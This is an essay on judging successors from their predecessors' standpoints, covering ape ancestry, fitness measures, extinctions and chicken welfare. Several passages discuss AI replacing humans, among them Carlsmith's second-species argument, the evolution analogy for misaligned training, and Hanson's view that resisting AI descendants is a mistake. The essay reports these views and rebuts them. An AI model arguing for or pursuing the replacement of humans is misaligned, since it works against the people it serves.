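# How to judge successors from the standpoint of their predecessors

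## What it means to judge successors from their predecessors' standpoint

Humans descended from apes that lived several million years ago, and may in time build artificial minds that take over much of what people now do. Such a chain is a lineage, a line of descent in which each kind of agent or organism arises from an earlier one by biology, culture or design. An earlier member of a lineage is a predecessor, and a later kind that descends from it, replaces it or takes over from it is a successor. People who ask whether a succession turned out well need a standard, and one natural place to look is the predecessors' standpoint. But that standpoint can mean several different standards, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same case.

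### The ape question

A newcomer to an online forum about reasoning and AI once asked whether the apes from which humans descend should have allowed human evolution or stopped it, had they been able to choose. The newcomer was unsure. Apes would very likely be better off without humans, which is a reason to stop it. But the arrival of humans was perhaps good from some other standpoint, such as that of the Earth or the universe, and most humans certainly think it was good. The newcomer then asked whether people are now in the same position with AI, and whether some standpoint wider than humanity's might favour developing it even at a risk to human civilisation.

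One commenter called the question incoherent, arguing that human evolution was good by human values, perhaps bad by ape values, and has no moral value independent of those. An AI takeover, the commenter added, would be bad by human values. Another commenter strongly disagreed, replying that humans are still apes and that, as long as they survive, they are a good outcome by their ancestors' values, even if competing cousin species would object.

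A further reply split the question into parts. The commenter thought that the pre-human apes, if somehow made intelligent enough to understand what was at stake, would probably have endorsed their remote descendants becoming as intelligent as humans. The commenter doubted that it was meaningful to ask whether the apes would also have endorsed what humans went on to do with that intelligence, since so much depends on which values and ways of reasoning one adds along with the extra intelligence. Animals outside the human line, in the commenter's view, would very likely have endorsed none of it. The commenter dismissed the good of the Earth as a consideration because the Earth is a ball of rock.

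These people all accept that humans have done well and that many other animals have not. They disagree mostly about what "good" means.

### Three senses of "good"

Suppose a retired fisherman's daughter becomes a surgeon in a distant city instead of taking over his boat. Something is *good for someone* when it serves that being's interests or welfare. In this sense her career may well be bad for him, because nobody runs the boat and he sees her twice a year. Something is *good by someone's values* when it ranks high according to what that being cares about, whether or not the being benefits. If he always hoped she would get away from the sea and do something difficult, her career is excellent by his values, and he can think so even while he is lonely. *Impartial value* is goodness that gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. By that measure, his loneliness counts as much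 as the same loneliness in a stranger, and the benefit to the patients whose lives she saves probably outweighs it.

A different career would make the senses diverge in a different way. If she makes a fortune selling cigarettes and spends some of it on his care, she has done well for him, and he may even be proud of her, but from an impartial standpoint she has done very badly.

The newcomer's remark that apes would be better off without humans is a claim about what is good *for* apes. The appeal to the Earth or the universe is a clumsy appeal to impartial value, since a planet has no interests and the speaker presumably means everything that lives on it. The commenter who called the question incoherent was talking about what is good by someone's values. The commenter who said that the ancestors had done well seemed to be doing the same, but that argument starts from the survival of the ancestors'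 descendants, which is roughly what biologists mean by evolutionary fitness, and concludes that the ancestors' values were satisfied. It therefore needs the premise that the ancestors cared about having descendants in the far future.

That premise is doubtful. Chimpanzee mothers spend years caring for their offspring, according to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* (Wilson, 2021), a review of the field study that Jane Goodall began in Tanzania in 1960. This is decent evidence that an ape can care about an infant, but very little evidence about whether an ape could care how that infant's descendants fare hundreds of thousands of generations later.

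It is also unclear whether apes have values at all. In *Evolution and Value* (2014), the biologist Francisco Ayala describes moral values as standards that people accept and use to judge conduct right or wrong, and he calls values a universal attribute of humankind. His epigraph is a line by the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson, who called man "*the* ethical animal". The primatologist Frans de Waal, by contrast, defends a strong continuity between human and animal behaviour, even in morality, according to Electronic Book Review's *A Critical Notice on a Book on Primates and Philosophers*.

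This quarrel matters less to the ape question than it might seem. An animal that accepts no standards of conduct can still prefer fruit to leaves and a live infant to a dead one, and such preferences are enough to rank an outcome high or low by its values. But they don't give it an opinion about language or cities. That is why people are tempted to imagine an ape with added intelligence and ask about its reflective values, meaning what it would value after learning more and thinking longer, in ways it would accept. The weakness of this exercise is the one the commenter worried about, that whoever imagines the ape may slip something in along with the intelligence.

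### Outcome, process and choice

People who agree on a sense of "good" may still be judging different things. Some may be judging the result, a world with humans nearly everywhere and the other great apes endangered. Others may be judging the process that led there, millions of years of natural selection, which works largely through early death and failure to breed. A person can be glad of the result and think the process terrible, much as a surgeon might love her work and still resent the teacher who bullied her into it.

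Judging a succession can also involve judging the choice to allow it. No ape ever faced that choice, which is why the newcomer had to imagine that the apes controlled events. A 2024 Taipei Times commentary on AI contrasts the human lineage, which it describes as arising "by pure chance", with machines, which people would be creating on purpose. If people choose to allow a succession, judging their choice requires considering what they could have known, because the outcome alone does not show whether they chose well. A father who pays for his son's flying lessons has not chosen badly merely because an engine fails ten years later.

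It is hard to draw conclusions from a thought experiment in which apes can veto human evolution. An ape with no idea what humans would turn out to be could only have used the veto at random, not wisely or foolishly. An ape that foresaw agriculture, medicine and the felling of the forests would be so unusual that its decision would tell us little about what ordinary apes had reason to do. Stopping human evolution also would not have kept the apes as they were. Their descendants would have continued to change, so a fair verdict on the choice would compare humans with whatever those descendants would have become, and nobody knows what that is.

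Separating the outcome from the choice also removes an apparent contradiction. Someone may hold both that the world is impartially better for having humans in it and that the apes, if they had been choosing for their own kind, would have had good reason to refuse. These claims are compatible because the first is about a state of affairs and the second is about a decision by interested parties. The goodness of the outcome does not settle whether interested parties may favour their own kind in this way.

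In another online discussion, about whether a superintelligent AI would treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees, a participant objected that the cases are not closely alike because people will build such an AI, whereas humans developed from chimps. The point about building is fair, but it is a very common mistake to think that humans developed from chimps.

### Ancestors and cousins

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, now extinct, that was neither a human nor a chimpanzee. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the two lines to 5.5–6.3 million years ago; other estimates have ranged from about 5 to 13 million. Chimpanzees and bonobos are "our cousins, not our ancestors", as Wilson puts it, and both lines have kept evolving since the split.

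Arguments about AI often treat living apes, which are humans' cousins, as humans' ancestors. In *AI*, a set of lecture slides, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asks, "Are gorillas glad they created humans?" The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) with a similar line, that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans". Neither species created humans. The Taipei Times commentary explicitly conflates living apes with the ancestors they share with humans. It claims that gorillas stayed at the biological level of those ancestors, and that the ancestors brought about "their own marginalization" by producing the human line. But the apes that humans have marginalised are the ones alive today. Gorillas have also evolved since then, and Wilson cites studies of skull development that count against calling any African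 ape species simply primitive.

The "March of Progress", the picture of a row of slumped apes that ends in an upright human, may be partly to blame, because it makes living apes look like earlier stages of ourselves. The anthropology magazine Sapiens complains that the idea behind it, of life climbing towards greater complexity with humans at the top, persists in anthropology.

Chimpanzees and the ancestors we share with them have different stakes in human evolution, so confusing them matters. Living chimpanzees can lose their forests to people, so human evolution can make them worse off. The shared ancestors died millions of years before there were any people, and on many views of welfare, nothing that happens so long after a creature's death can make it better or worse off. If human evolution was bad from the ancestors' standpoint, it must have been bad by their values, and the harm to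 living chimpanzees does not show that.

Chimpanzees are only a partial guide to what the ancestors were like. Wilson thinks that the common ancestor probably resembled chimpanzees and bonobos more than humans in many important ways; it surely had no language and no cooking. But chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close to humans and live quite differently, so inferring what the ancestors would have wanted from one species would probably lead to different conclusions than inferring it from the other. Among chimpanzees, males form coalitions and dominate females, and neighbouring communities are hostile, sometimes lethally so. Among bonobos, females form coalitions and dominate, members of different communities may spend days together and share food, and researchers have not confirmed a single case of one bonobo killing another. In another reconstruction that Wilson describes, the ancestor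 lived like a gorilla, in groups with one male and several females. Fossils from the period are scarce, and he calls all such reconstructions speculative.

The cheerful reply on the forum missed that chimpanzees and bonobos descend from the ancestral apes just as humans do. An ancestor that cared equally about all its descendants would have to weigh the losses of chimpanzees and bonobos against the gains of humans.

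The word "ape" makes this easier to overlook. Biologists now classify humans as one of the eight living species of great ape, so "bad for apes" may or may not include us. People argued about where to draw this boundary well before Darwin. *Apes and the Idea of Kindred*, an essay by the philosopher Stephen Clark, describes how the eighteenth-century judge Lord Monboddo counted apes within "our kind", while J. G. Herder insisted that the animal he called the Pongo, probably the chimpanzee, "is not your brother".

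 (his sentence takes in the gibbon too, and runs "neither the Pongo" nor the gibbon "is your brother").

None of this defeats Russell and Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's "second species" argument starts from the premise that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes that this is scary. He says the logic is far from airtight. The argument depends on a weaker species living beside a stronger one, so the cousins are the right comparison. With AI, the same people could be both the builders and the neighbours, which may be why the two roles are so easily confused.

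### Whether any verdict is free of a standpoint

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, as claims in physics are. Anti-realists deny this, and many of them hold that a moral verdict always depends on the attitudes of some individual or group. If realism is right, the ape question may have an answer that holds for apes, humans and machines alike, and all of them could be wrong about it. If anti-realism is right, there is no fact about whether human evolution was good beyond how it ranks by ape values, human values or any other values. The commenter who found no independent moral value in human evolution took this second position.

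The dispute between moral realists and anti-realists leaves much of this question open. An anti-realist can still care about everyone's interests equally and judge human evolution by that standard, while admitting that the standard is their own. A realist still has to find out what the moral facts are, and the history of life does not obviously reveal them. The New Atlantis recounts that the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked attempts to define "good" by some other property, including evolutionary progress. His student C. D. Broad wrote in 1944 that he could not see how evolutionary theory bore directly on whether any state of affairs, process or experience was intrinsically good. If they are right, the fact that humans came later or became dominant does not by itself make their arrival good.

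### The standards in question

Each of these questions puts a different standard to the ape case:

- Do the ancestral apes still have living descendants, and how far have those descendants spread?
- How have species outside the human line fared since humans appeared?
- Does the present world rank high on what the ancestral apes cared about, or would have cared about had they understood more?
- Are humans close enough kin to those apes, through a long run of small changes, for human success to count as theirs?
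- If equal interests count equally, do the lives that humans lead make the world better?
- Do humans, looking back, judge it good that they came to exist?

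## Judging by the survival and spread of the lineage

The forum commenter who called humans a good outcome for the ancestral apes had to assume that those apes cared about having descendants in the far future. A biological standard doesn't require that assumption, because under it a succession is good if the lineage survives and spreads, and bad if it shrinks or dies out, whatever its members thought or wanted.

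Survival and spread can be used to judge an oak or a bacterium as easily as an ape, without guessing what a more intelligent ape would have wanted. Anyone can check the answer by counting. The standard also offers some protection against self-flattery, because people who ask which species has done best tend to look at technology and control of the environment, which humans are good at. The philosopher Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls this reasoning circular. Survival also matters on most other standards, since an extinct lineage has no members to lead good lives or carry on anything their ancestors cared about.

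The trouble is that "survival and spread" covers several different quantities.

### What to count

Biologists call success at surviving and reproducing *fitness*, and *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* (2013) discusses four major definitions of it. Under the "tautological" definition, the fittest organisms are those that leave the most offspring, so "survival of the fittest" is true by definition. Darwinian fitness is usually understood as the number of offspring an organism can be expected to leave, given its traits and environment. Inclusive fitness adds the organism's effect on its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related to it. A woman passes on half her genes to a child and shares about a quarter with a niece, so two nieces who survive because of her help count as much as one extra child of her own. Thodayan fitness, named after the geneticist J. M. Thoday, is the chance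 that a population alive now will have descendants after a very long time.

A lineage can reproduce well in the short term and still be unlikely to survive in the long term. For example, birds that live on a single volcanic island may raise plenty of chicks every year but have poor prospects over a million years.

Thodayan fitness is the closest of these to what people mean when they ask whether a lineage is doing well. Darwinian and inclusive fitness normally compare members of the same population, so it is imprecise to say that humans are fitter than chimpanzees. People who say it usually mean that there are more humans.

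The human population is over eight billion. Nobody has an exact count of the other great apes, but surveys put chimpanzees and western gorillas in the low hundreds of thousands each and the remaining species lower, so there are probably fewer than a million in the wild, and more than eight thousand people for each of them. All seven of the other species are Endangered or Critically Endangered, according to a report for CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* explains that apes also breed too slowly to replace those they keep losing to poaching, disease and forest clearing.

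Mountain gorillas are increasing under intensive protection, according to the German natural history museum Senckenberg. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC* reports that the estimate for Grauer's gorilla, which lives in the Democratic Republic of Congo, rose from 3,800 to 6,800 after nine years of surveys. This rise probably reflects better counting more than extra gorillas. Orangutans on Sumatra have declined further since the 2011 census, according to Orangutan Outreach's *New Study Shows Decline in Orangutan Populations*, which summarises a paper from June 2026. These changes are all too small to alter the comparison with humans.

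The result depends on when the count is taken. Klotz puts the human population of 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand, roughly the number of chimpanzees today. Anyone counting apes then would have had little reason to single out humans. The result also depends on whether living things are counted or weighed. By weight, plants come first, bacteria come second with about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, and humans are a negligible fraction of the total.

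### How long a kind lasts

Klotz's own choice of measure is persistence, or how long a lineage endures before it goes extinct. He argues that it is a precondition for every other kind of success and that it doesn't favour clever species from the start. His target is the belief that general intelligence, the flexible ability to solve problems of many kinds, is obviously a superb biological adaptation. These are his figures, with the ratios worked out from them:

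| Lineage | Time it has existed | Compared with *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years | 1 |
| Crocodilians | roughly 250 million years | about 830 times as long |
| Sharks | over 400 million years | over 1,300 times |
| Horseshoe crabs | over 450 million years | about 1,500 times |
| Nautiloids | about 500 million years | about 1,700 times |
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7–3.5 billion years | at least 9,000 times |

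None of the older lineages has general intelligence, and Klotz argues that cleverness did not help animals survive mass extinctions. When an asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three quarters of all species, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammal brains grew larger afterwards. He also cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear fewer at a time.

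Klotz's last argument concerns risks that humans have created for themselves. *Homo sapiens* took around 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. In his view the threat is inherent in the trait, because a species that can remake its environment can also wreck it. He concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is at best unproven and may be negative.

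The argument about self-made risks is the most interesting part. The table is the weakest, since it compares one species, *Homo sapiens*, with horseshoe crabs and sharks, which are large groups containing many extinct species. Mammals as a group go back roughly 200 million years. Palaeontologists often put the typical life of a mammal species at around a million years, so *Homo sapiens*, at 300,000 years old, has not yet had time to do well or badly. The mass extinctions don't test general intelligence either, since no animal that lived through one had it. Klotz accepts that the human record is too short to settle anything and that his comparison suffers from survivorship bias, since it leaves out the many simple lineages that vanished early.

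Persistence is also ambiguous, which is a deeper problem for using it to judge successors. Humans and cyanobacteria both descend in an unbroken line from early life, so neither line is older, but cyanobacteria have changed much less. If persistence means staying recognisably the same kind of thing, every successor has persisted for no time when it first appears, and the ancestral apes failed as soon as their descendants became noticeably different from them. If it means having living descendants, the ancestral apes have persisted to the present, partly through humans.

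### Whether humans are evolution's success or its failure

Much of the recent argument over humanity's biological success has come from people who work on AI safety. They worry that training an AI system to do one thing may produce a system that pursues another, and they often cite human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection spread genes that were good at getting copied, but it eventually produced humans, many of whom use condoms to avoid having children.

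Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, draws the opposite conclusion from this precedent. He argues that if evolution has a goal, it is something like maximizing the number of copies of a species' genes, and that by this measure humans beat a typical great ape species by a factor of more than ten thousand. Population figures support the comparison. He doesn't see the many people without children as a problem for his argument, since in many species most individuals leave no offspring. He adds that if intelligence regularly made animals stop breeding, we might expect to find traces of clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. The absence of such traces is weak evidence, because as far as anyone knows, no lineage but ours has built cities or come close to it.

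His main opponent, who wrote under the name TekhneMakre, replied that evolution promotes genes that increase their *relative* frequency, or share of the gene pool, rather than their absolute number. Most people are plainly not trying to increase their own genes' share. Few men are interested in donating sperm, and many couples who could raise more children take care not to conceive them. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between the two, TekhneMakre adds that the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself is repellent, and that some people hope to end the copying of DNA altogether.

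The difference between number and share shows up in the Price equation, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes as the central equation for the evolution of traits. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term covers differences between parents and their offspring, and it is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly.

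Suppose that half of a population of simple organisms carries a gene. Carriers leave three offspring each and the rest leave two. The carriers' share rises from 50% to 60%, and the population grows to two and a half times its original size. Now suppose instead that carriers leave 0.3 offspring on average and the rest leave 0.2. The share again rises from 50% to 60%, but the population shrinks by three quarters. The equation gives the same answer in both cases because it divides by the average number of offspring.

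A gene can spread while its species collapses. TekhneMakre describes a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Such a gene can take over completely even if the species then dies out. If so, Klotz was too quick to suggest that only general intelligence endangers its own species. Another commenter on Cannell's essay objected that a measure must be wrong if it gives the highest score to a gene that reached every member of a population by cutting that population from a million to ten. Cannell answers that such a gene can fail in the long run by being too successful, and that this selects for defences against it in the larger system that carries it.

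Cannell and TekhneMakre are each right about their chosen measure. Relative frequency describes how selection works within a species, and total numbers are closer to what people mean by a species doing well. TekhneMakre grants that the two measures coincide while a population has room to grow, but thinks this never lasts long. Humans have had an unusual amount of room for the past ten thousand years.

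They also disagree about which evidence counts. Cannell wants to judge by history alone and considers predictions of a future collapse circular. TekhneMakre thinks people's stated aims are already evidence of what they will do once they have more power. Fertility could support either view. A commenter on Cannell's essay put the world rate at 2.3 children per woman, a little above the 2.1 that keeps a population steady, and expected groups that have many children to replace those that have few. Another replied that the people with the most choice about family size tend to choose small families, and that culture can spread this habit faster than natural selection can reverse it.

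If people eventually replaced their DNA with something else, Cannell's measure and TekhneMakre's could both stop applying. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, offers a broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She suggests that selection, in the broadest sense, favours existence. Humans may do astonishingly well by that measure if they or some important part of them spread through the galaxy, with or without genes. But the measure also covers ideas that stick in the mind and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. One commenter objected that it would make the burnt-out universe of the far future a triumph, since that universe will last a very long time. Another thought there was no right answer, because the history of life is equally consistent with selection rewarding DNA and with selection rewarding any material that carries inherited information. These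 two interpretations lead to opposite judgements of a future without DNA.

### Hanson's argument from descent

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on AI in the 1980s and early 1990s, takes the wide reading and draws a practical conclusion from it in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a later defence.

1. Things that cause similar things to exist later, with the same tendency, become more common. This is the general theory of selection, and the similar later things are "descendants".
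2. Creatures shaped by selection therefore tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, while staying wary of rivals who live alongside them.
3. Nothing in the theory mentions DNA. Human evolution has for a long time been mostly cultural, so a person's "genes" in the wide sense include whatever parts of culture shape behaviour.
4. People are giving AIs a great deal of that culture, including humour, friendship, law and markets, and AIs will pass much of it on when they help to build other AIs.
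5. Future AIs are therefore "literally our descendants", and to fight them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

To make the conclusion feel less odd, Hanson imagines someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stay. He says that before there are any settlers, it makes no sense to take Earth's side against them, since they would be descendants too.

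The claim about the theory is sound, because the Price equation contains no genetics. Hendrycks relies on this generality when he applies natural selection to AI. The date in step 3 is less certain, because Hanson says in one essay that culture has dominated for at least ten thousand years and in the other for many hundreds of thousands. One commenter correctly objected that biologists normally use "descendant" for biological offspring, but Hanson could use another word without changing his argument.

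*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, makes a better objection. It argues that Hanson confuses genes with *memes*, units of culture that people copy from one another. A person carries several kinds of inheritance, each with its own descendants. AIs would inherit memes but no DNA, unless somebody went to a lot of trouble to pass it on. If they replaced humans, the memetic lineage would flourish and the genetic one would end. On this view, resistance to replacement is what one would expect when lineages compete, not an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria people excrete as their descendants, though nobody feels obliged to accommodate them.

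Genes and memes can conflict. Celibate priests pass on a tradition but don't have children. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread from mind to mind and led to the deaths of millions of Germans, including many who believed in it. Another post on the memetics blog blames memes for the fall in birth rates in most Western countries. It argues that people now get most of their ideas from outside the family, so an idea can spread even if it leads people who hold it not to have children. This may partly explain the decline, but the post doesn't test it against more ordinary explanations, such as lower child mortality or the cost of raising a child.

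Hanson can partly answer this objection, because he doesn't think all descendants deserve equal indulgence. Someone who kicks a pebble into another pebble has "descendants" of a sort, but the pebbles share little with the kicker and soon stop rolling. He says the descendants most worth indulging inherit more of one's features, need one's support more, do less harm to one's other descendants, and are more likely to spread widely. An AI that displaced people's grandchildren would badly fail the condition about harm, so even someone who accepts the whole argument would have to ask what a particular AI was likely to do to their other descendants.

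### What selection cannot approve of

Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones. Selection can't approve or disapprove of anything, so the sentence can only mean that creatures that favoured their own generation left fewer descendants than creatures that didn't. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that someone who favours their own generation has made a mistake, just as a couple who decide against a third child haven't made a mistake merely because they may leave fewer descendants.

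During the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution. Evolution is not an agent and has no goals for the long-run future. TekhneMakre kept a narrower claim, that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a creature that pursues another. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* similarly proposes understanding fitness as a measure of how intense selection is. A commenter on another essay, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, agreed that calling fitness evolution's "objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still thought human evolution was a reasonable analogy for what can go wrong in training an AI. The analogy can be reasonable because it depends only on TekhneMakre's narrower claim.

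Cannell answers that computer scientists write evolutionary programs that do optimise, and that the direction in which a process pushes the world may as well be called its goal. But a "goal" in this sense only describes where the process tends to go, and gives nobody a reason to want to go there. Klotz concedes this when he says that he does not derive what people ought to do from evolutionary facts. Selection theory by itself also settles little about what people should do. Hanson and Hendrycks both apply it to AI, but Hanson concludes that people should let their artificial descendants adapt and choose what to become, while Hendrycks concludes that people should work to restrain the selection of selfish AIs.

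The biological standard therefore represents someone's standpoint, including an ancestor's, only if that person adopts it. A person who cares about having descendants for their own sake can use it sincerely. For everyone else, it supplies facts that other standards may need, such as whether a lineage is still alive, how many branches it has, whether its numbers are rising and whether a single disaster could end it. Those numbers don't measure how well its members live. Cattle have a greater total mass than humans, but few people would say that cattle in feedlots live well.

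Even these facts need careful interpretation, because the number of living descendants can stay almost the same when whole branches die out. The last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos has over eight billion living descendants, nearly all of them human. If every chimpanzee and bonobo died tomorrow, that number would fall by less than a hundredth of one per cent, but the ancestor would have lost two of its three surviving branches.

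## Judging by what happens to species outside the lineage

Chimpanzees, mammoths, cod and chickens have no human descendants whose success could offset their losses. Human success matters to these animals only through how it affects them.

Outsiders can therefore reach the opposite verdict from ancestors even when they agree on the facts. An ape that cared about its remote descendants might think eight billion of them well worth the loss of some forest. A mammoth would have faced human hunters without having any human descendants. Other outsiders have benefited, such as rats and wheat, which have spread almost everywhere that people have. White-tailed deer now have a greater total mass than any other species of wild land mammal, partly because of human activity, according to the Weizmann Institute's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023).

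### Extinctions after humans arrived

Large animals have lost the most. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammal from the recent geological past with an average adult weight of a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to AD 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. The paper's count of extinct land mammals weighing 100 kilograms or more is 134 species.

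They think humans caused most of this. The losses came mainly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and reached New Zealand only about 600 years ago, so no single event can explain them. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe, yet elephants and their relatives survived all of them in Europe, where they had lived for 18 million years. Few plants and small animals on the continents went extinct during the period, which would be surprising if climate had caused the extinctions.

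Other researchers are less sure. *Destructive by nature?* notes that archaeologists have found few sites with both human traces and the remains of these animals, and that two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to humans. In *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) model a combination of the two, in which a harsh climate weakened the populations and the spread of humans then wiped them out. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, accepts that extinctions track human arrival worldwide but says the role of hunting is still disputed. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* reports that in the wetter parts of the island, foragers were present more than 4,000 years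 ago but the large animals collapsed only about 1,000 years ago. That counts against rapid slaughter by newcomers, but not against something people did later. Humans were probably decisive in many places, though not always through hunting.

The recent record is better. *Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years, and adds that many small invertebrates have surely vanished unnoticed. Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are threatened. They also report recoveries, mostly in rich countries. Europe, for example, has more than 19 times as many wolves as in the early 1960s.

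### What the survivors weigh

A species can shrink to a few hundred animals without adding to the count of extinctions, so some biologists estimate the total weight of populations instead. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the carbon in all living things. It puts livestock at about 0.1 billion tonnes, humans at 0.06 and wild mammals at 0.007, which makes wild mammals about 4% of the mammal total. A revision from the same laboratory gives live weights, which the Weizmann Institute summarizes as 630 million tonnes of livestock, 390 million of humans, 40 million of wild marine mammals and 20 million of wild land mammals. *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (Our World in Data, 2025) includes pets and gives shares of 59% for livestock and pets, 36% for humans and 5% for wild mammals.

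The wild figures are the least certain. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, the paper behind the revision, gives a range of 20 to 80 million tonnes for marine mammals alone. Critics led by Luca Santini multiplied local population densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes from just 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) replied in *Reply to Santini et al* that by this method Australia would have twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every person. The dispute makes little difference to the overall picture, because using the critics' 55 million tonnes would raise the wild share to eight or nine per cent, plus whatever the remaining species weigh.

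The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen about 70%, from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammals have fallen to about a sixth of their prehuman weight, while the total weight of all mammals has risen fourfold because of people and livestock. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who repeat these figures ignore how uncertain the prehuman estimate is. If ancient herds were larger than estimated, the decline in wild mammals is even greater and the overall rise is smaller.

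### The case of the chicken

People slaughtered about 85.4 billion land animals in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2025), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is more than ten for every person alive, and it is an undercount because some countries don't report every species. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that such totals also leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills. The total excludes fish, which the FAO records by weight. The great majority of the land animals are chickens, over 73 billion in 2021 according to the trade news site Green Queen.

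Chickens descend mainly from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia. Nobody knows how many junglefowl there were before domestication, but one rough guess is tens of millions. Thornton (2019) puts the number of chickens alive at any one time at 19 billion. If population is the measure, humans have been very good for this bird.

Judging by average welfare gives the opposite result. Green Queen reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Breeders have produced meat chickens that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, and many go lame under their own weight. Where the law still allows bare cages, a laying hen may have less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. Junglefowl also have hard lives, and many of their chicks die within days. Average welfare has probably fallen, but how far depends on how much the short lives of those chicks count.

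Total welfare is the number of birds multiplied by their average welfare. The welfare scores in this example are invented, and zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the bird.

| | Birds alive | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild junglefowl | 50 million | +2 | +100 million |
| Chickens, if their lives are slightly good | 20 billion | +0.1 | +2 billion |
| Chickens, if their lives are slightly bad | 20 billion | −0.1 | −2 billion |

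With so many birds, a small disagreement about their average welfare can turn an enormous gain into an enormous loss. Researchers can measure how hard a hen will push at a door to reach a nest box, or how lame a flock is, but no experiment measures whether a life as a whole is worth living, so someone has to judge that. Suppose that 74% of chickens live in confinement, that those lives are bad, and that the rest are good. For total welfare to be positive, the average unconfined life would have to be at least 2.8 times as good as the average confined life is bad (0.74 / 0.26). The confined share is probably higher for chickens than for all farmed animals, since cattle and sheep more often graze outdoors.

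Whether one counts lives or days lived also matters. Farmers replace meat birds every few weeks, so meat birds dominate a count of lives. Laying hens often live for more than a year, so they make up a larger share of a count of days.

The judgment also depends on when it is made. One writer on an online forum imagines the view of a chicken in 1700, when most chickens lived in small household flocks, scratched about outdoors by day and slept safe from foxes. Their numbers had multiplied and the writer thinks their lives were fairly good, so a chicken could have cited all three measures as grounds for optimism. The writer attributes these conditions to disease, which would have killed the birds if thousands had been crowded together. Antibiotics, vaccines and feed with added vitamin D later made crowding possible, and farmers no longer needed to keep chickens in a way that suited the chickens.

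### Whether a species can be harmed

Judging by population implies that the chicken species can flourish even while most chickens suffer. Population makes sense as a measure of success, but a large population is good *for* the species only if a species can have interests.

The philosopher Lawrence Johnson argues in *A Morally Deep World* (1991) that a species can have interests. He sees a species as a living process that maintains itself while its members come and go, much as a body outlasts its cells. Whatever keeps the process going is in the species' interest, whether or not the species feels anything. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston holds that each organism carries a form of life for a while and passes it on, and that the form matters more than any one carrier. He calls extinction "superkilling" because it ends the form along with the individuals. Accordingly, he defended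 the shooting of feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save a few endangered kinds of plant.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things before it can have any interests. A boy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't harm the stone's interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. A species has no feelings apart from those of its members, so on this view only the members can be harmed.

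If a rare species of deer stopped breeding for some painless reason, while every living deer had a long and contented life, Rolston would see a grave loss to the species. Singer could regret the happy deer that would never be born, or the effects on other animals, but he could not say that the species itself was harmed.

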